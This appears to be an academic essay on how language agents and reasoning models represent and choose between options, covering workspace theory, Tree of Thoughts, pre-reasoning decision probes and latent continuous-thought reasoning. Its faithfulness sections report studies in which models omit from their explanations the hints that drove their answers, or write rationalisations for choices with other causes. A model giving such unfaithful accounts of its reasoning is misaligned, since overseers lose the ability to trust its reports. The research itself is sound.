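A language agent is a program built around a language model. The model does the reasoning, while ordinary code determines what text the model receives and what happens to its output. The agent's beliefs, goals and plans are sentences in a file.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) discusses agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town described in text. Each agent records its observations and plans in a "memory stream", and a language model scores every entry for importance. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by a weighted sum of importance, recency and relevance to the situation, and the model receives only the top-ranked entries.

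For example, the junction robot's model could write "Option 1: go left to the charger" and "Option 2: go right to the tool", assess each option in a sentence or two, and store "Go left, because the battery is low". The code that drives the wheels and the process that plans tomorrow's route could then both retrieve that line. These options are explicit in every sense, because they are easy to use, have many uses and are already in words.

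But text helps only if the agent retrieves it. Suppose the three scores each run from 0 to 1 and count equally. This morning's plan to charge scores 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for recency and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.6. A week-old note that the charger is broken scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9, a total of 1.6. If the cut-off is 2, the robot will retrieve the plan but not the note, so it will drive to the broken charger despite assessing both options carefully.

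Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents come close to having a global workspace. They think workspace theory requires parallel modules, competition for entry to the workspace, and broadcast of its contents. The current contents must also influence what enters next, and the workspace must work on them to make them more coherent.

The memory stream does much of what a workspace should do, but everything an agent processes enters it without competition, and the agent has no clearly separate modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore propose separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A competition function would let 50 items through at a time: the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-scoring items from the other two modules. Programmers could make these changes with existing technology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, if workspace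 theory is correct, the resulting agent would have experiences as well as access consciousness.

One objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet, since a network of about five neurons might come close. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic but reply that critics must name what such a network lacks. If the missing feature is the capacity to think, or a point of view, they believe language agents have it or could easily acquire it.

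Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's workspace has room for 50 items, so it could hold every option at once, whereas LIDA broadcasts its proposals one at a time. They doubt that a workspace must be small, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would surely still be conscious. But they argue from the design alone and do not test whether their agent would choose better than Park's.

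### Searching through written options

When a language model reasons in writing, it produces a chain of thought, which is usually a single line of reasoning. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, consider several lines. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A program guided the model through the search:

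1. It asked the model to propose possible next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. It asked the model three times whether 24 was still reachable from each result, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the possible answers.
3. It kept the five most promising results and repeated the process from each of them.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with this search. When the program kept only one result at each step, the model solved 45%. The search's extra computation does not explain the whole gain, because taking the best of 100 separate chains for each game solved only 49%. About 60% of single chains had already failed after their first step, so comparing options early helped. This is strong evidence that explicit alternatives helped a 2023 model choose well, at least in a puzzle where a bad first step makes the game unsolvable.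 But as with Leela's search, an outside program organised the comparison.

Newer reasoning models can do much of this themselves. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In it, the models can try an approach, check it and go back.

Many systems also write several chains in parallel and take the most common answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a version that writes one chain first and then branches off where the model was unsure how to continue. It performed about as well with 7–30% fewer tokens. A majority vote compares only the final answers, so a good argument in one chain can't help the others. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) presents a system that addresses this. Each chain keeps its own history, but at regular intervals the system collects new findings in a common pool that it can broadcast to every chain.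 This resembles a workspace whose specialists are copies of the same model.

### Deciding before writing

A model might write out and assess three options after it has already chosen one. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions two small reasoning models made before writing anything. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function. The team trained probes on the models' activity just before the first word of reasoning. Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random case where the model used a tool above a random case where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of tasks, and the early decision matched the one at the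 end of the reasoning over 80% of the time.

The team then steered the models by adding the average difference between "tool" and "no tool" activity. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction. Steering with an unrelated pattern of similar size reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The model normally replied that it couldn't play songs. When steered, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

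The written argument in that case justified a choice that had another cause. But the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so they also changed its reasoning. For one of the models, steering towards a tool reversed 62% of decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it answered directly. This suggests that the reasoning had some influence, although the longer text also gave the steering more opportunities to work. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering only the reasoning shifted choices in several tasks about as much as steering everything the model wrote, which suggests that much of the effect passes through the reasoning.

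Whether the decision comes before the written reasoning seems to depend on how hard the question is. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Before the models began to reason, probes could predict their answers almost perfectly for questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, with scores of at least 0.98. For logical deduction, the scores were only 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out their reasoning also helped the models most on logical deduction, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

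Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with dots, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The models could therefore answer these questions without the written reasoning, but it still influenced their answers when it was there.

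*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar contrast for decisions to intervene or hold back. A probe predicted the decision with a score of 0.997 when the model answered directly, but 0.66 when it reasoned first, little better than the 0.63 obtained from the wording of the prompt alone.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out what the rival views predict. If the reasoning happens in the written chain, editing the text should affect answers most. If it happens in hidden states, changing them should alter the reasoning even when the text is incomplete or unfaithful. Both kinds of change had large effects in these experiments, so neither view seems right for every task. It seems more plausible that models decide at once when they can and use the text when they can't, much as LIDA deliberates only when a single cycle does not produce a suitable response.

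### Reasons left out of the text

Researchers also test faithfulness by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models often don't mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model's answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning in 88% of cases but in the final answer in only 33%. In 12% it appeared in neither.

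These figures probably overstate how open the models are, because the analysis looked for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it relied on it. The scoring method also makes a large difference. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 69.7% of the outputs counted as faithful under one method and 82.6% under another.

The hint studies examine what favoured the chosen answer, not whether the model used the options it rejected. Cox and colleagues' experiment with misleading reasoning comes closer, since it shows that changing which answer the text supports can change the model's selection. But they replaced a whole argument, and isolating the role of a rejected option would require editing only the model's written assessment of that option.

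### Reasoning without words

A model that reasons in writing has to commit to one token at a time. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the model's final internal state, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input instead of the token the model would normally select.

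Training begins with written reasoning. In later stages, continuous thoughts replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. Training never specifies what a continuous thought should contain, only what text should follow it.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. For example, the model might read that Alex is a grimpus and that every grimpus is a rorpus, among many similar facts. It then has to find a route through this network of links to determine which of two categories Alex belongs to. The team interrupted the continuous thoughts to see what they contained, made the model continue in words, and measured the probability of each category it might name.

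In one puzzle, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33, after the first thought. After the second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach through "grimpus" but not through "lempus". It had apparently continued to consider the "grimpus" branch despite giving it a lower probability at first. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which extends every branch by one step before extending any of them further.

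The accuracy figures suggest a different explanation for the model's success.

| How the model reasons | ProsQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Not at all | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| With continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same training stages, with a fixed "pause" token for each thought | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same training stages, with nothing in place of the thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

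On ProsQA, the model did nearly as well without continuous thoughts, as long as its training removed the written steps in stages, so most of the gain came from the staged training. In mathematics, continuous thoughts helped, but less than writing out the steps.

### Many branches in one vector

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved that continuous thoughts can in principle carry out a breadth-first search. They considered a network of *n* points joined by arrows, with a starting point and two possible destinations. The model has to identify which destination is reachable, and only one is.

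They prove that a transformer with two layers can always do this using *D* continuous thoughts, where *D* is the network's diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get from one point to another. The same weights work for every network up to a chosen size. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the best method known takes a number of steps that grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of points. A network of 100 points with a diameter of 10 would therefore take 10 continuous thoughts, or on the order of 10,000 written steps. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many, so the real gap may be smaller.

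In the proof, the continuous thought after *c* steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of points reachable within *c* steps, $|V_c|$ is how many there are, and $u_v$ is the vector for point *v*. These vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The first layer records which two points each arrow joins. The second compares the current thought with the start of every arrow and, where they match, adds the point at the arrow's end. A filter then removes faint traces and makes the remaining points equally strong. At the end, the model compares the thought with the two destinations and gives the one that matches better.

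A small case shows how one vector can hold several options. Give the junction robot four possible actions:

- go left: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- go right: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- wait: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- call a technician: (0, 0, 0, 1)

Adding the vectors for the first three actions and dividing by √3 stores them in one vector, (0.577, 0.577, 0.577, 0). Multiplying an action's vector by this one entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score that shows whether the action is stored. The three stored actions each score 0.577, and calling a technician scores 0. The vector could also record a preference. If "go left" counts double, the sum is (2, 1, 1, 0), and dividing by √6 gives scores of 0.816, 0.408 and 0.408. The scores shrink as the number of stored options grows, and 100 equally weighted options would score 0.1 each.

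Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on puzzles with three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it was almost always right. Models of the same size that reasoned in writing, or not at all, got about 75% right, where guessing would give 50%. A 12-layer model that reasoned in writing got 83%. The continuous thoughts matched reachable points more closely than unreachable ones, and points on the correct route most closely of all. Nobody had trained the model to keep several branches open. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In a simplified version of the model, training limits how strongly the model favours any one branch, so it keeps exploring the others.

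The theorem is about finding what is reachable, which is only part of choosing a route. Suppose the charger lies beyond a lobby on the left and the tool is on the right. After three steps, the sum contains the junction, both corridors, the lobby, the tool and the charger. It would contain the same points if the lobby and charger were on the right and the tool on the left, so from the sum alone the robot could tell that the charger was reachable but not which way to turn. The prompt still contains the individual links, so the model could recover the route by searching backwards from the charger.

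### Are superposed options explicit?

Options stored like this are explicit on Kirsh's account, because a process that has the vector for "go left" can check in one operation whether that option is present. On Clark's account, they are explicit only to a limited degree, because Zhu and colleagues' construction uses a continuous thought only to extend the search and give the answer, even though every later step of the model can use it.

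The options are least explicit in the third sense, which requires that the system can report them. If researchers make the model continue in words, it names only one category. Hao and colleagues could see the others only by looking at the probabilities of words the model had not written.

Steiner's criterion, which rules out total overlap, can give a different result from Kirsh's. In the example with four actions, each action has its own number, so nothing overlaps. But suppose "go left" is (0.707, 0.707) and "go right" is (0.707, −0.707). These vectors are also perpendicular and of length 1. Their sum divided by √2 is (1, 0), so a single nonzero number represents both options, which looks like total overlap. Yet a process can check for each option in one operation, and each scores 0.707. Kirsh's criterion seems better for choice, because a process that compares options must be able to read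 them, even if they aren't stored in separate places.

### Whether trained models search this way

A proof that a model could hold many branches in one vector does not show that trained models do. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for such vectors in three kinds of model.

The first kind was an existing language model that received a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single token as input. It processed the mixture almost exactly as it would have processed the strongest token alone. The second kind was a pretrained model that then received Coconut training. Removing its continuous thoughts lowered its accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point, and the final answer was already dominant before the first thought. The third kind was trained from scratch with continuous thoughts. These models held several candidate steps at once,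 and removing the thoughts lowered the accuracy of a two-layer model from 94.5% to 13.8%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leads a model to pick one token in its last layers, which destroys any mixture. They also found that wide models learned the parallel search better than deep, narrow ones of the same total size. This fits the proof, which needs many dimensions because it gives every point its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

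In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared Coconut with a version that had the same staged training but used fixed tokens in place of continuous thoughts. The fixed-token version showed the same apparent breadth-first search, so this pattern is not good evidence that the continuous thoughts carry out a search. In the category puzzles, Coconut's thoughts seemed to hold several alternatives, but removing them hardly changed its accuracy (98.0% before and 97.8% after). Removing them in arithmetic cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, although the thoughts there rarely contained more than one candidate.

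Some experiments have found that the content of continuous thoughts affects the model's answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that transplanting a whole sequence of thoughts from one problem into another moved the model's answer towards the first problem's answer, and that the earliest thoughts had the most influence. This is good evidence that the thoughts can encode a plan or an answer, but it does not show that they encode competing ones.

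By contrast, *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) found that the content of continuous thoughts mattered little in a chess-playing language model. After reinforcement learning, 61% of the model's moves were legal. Replacing its thoughts with random noise, or with one fixed vector for every position, made no detectable difference. Removing them did slight harm, while replacing them with zeros reduced legal moves to 9%. Kshirsagar concludes that continuous thoughts mainly shaped the model's weights during training. If so, the model selects its moves largely through implicit processing, even though its design includes a place for holding alternatives. But the study tested only one model, and it was a poor player that still often made illegal moves.
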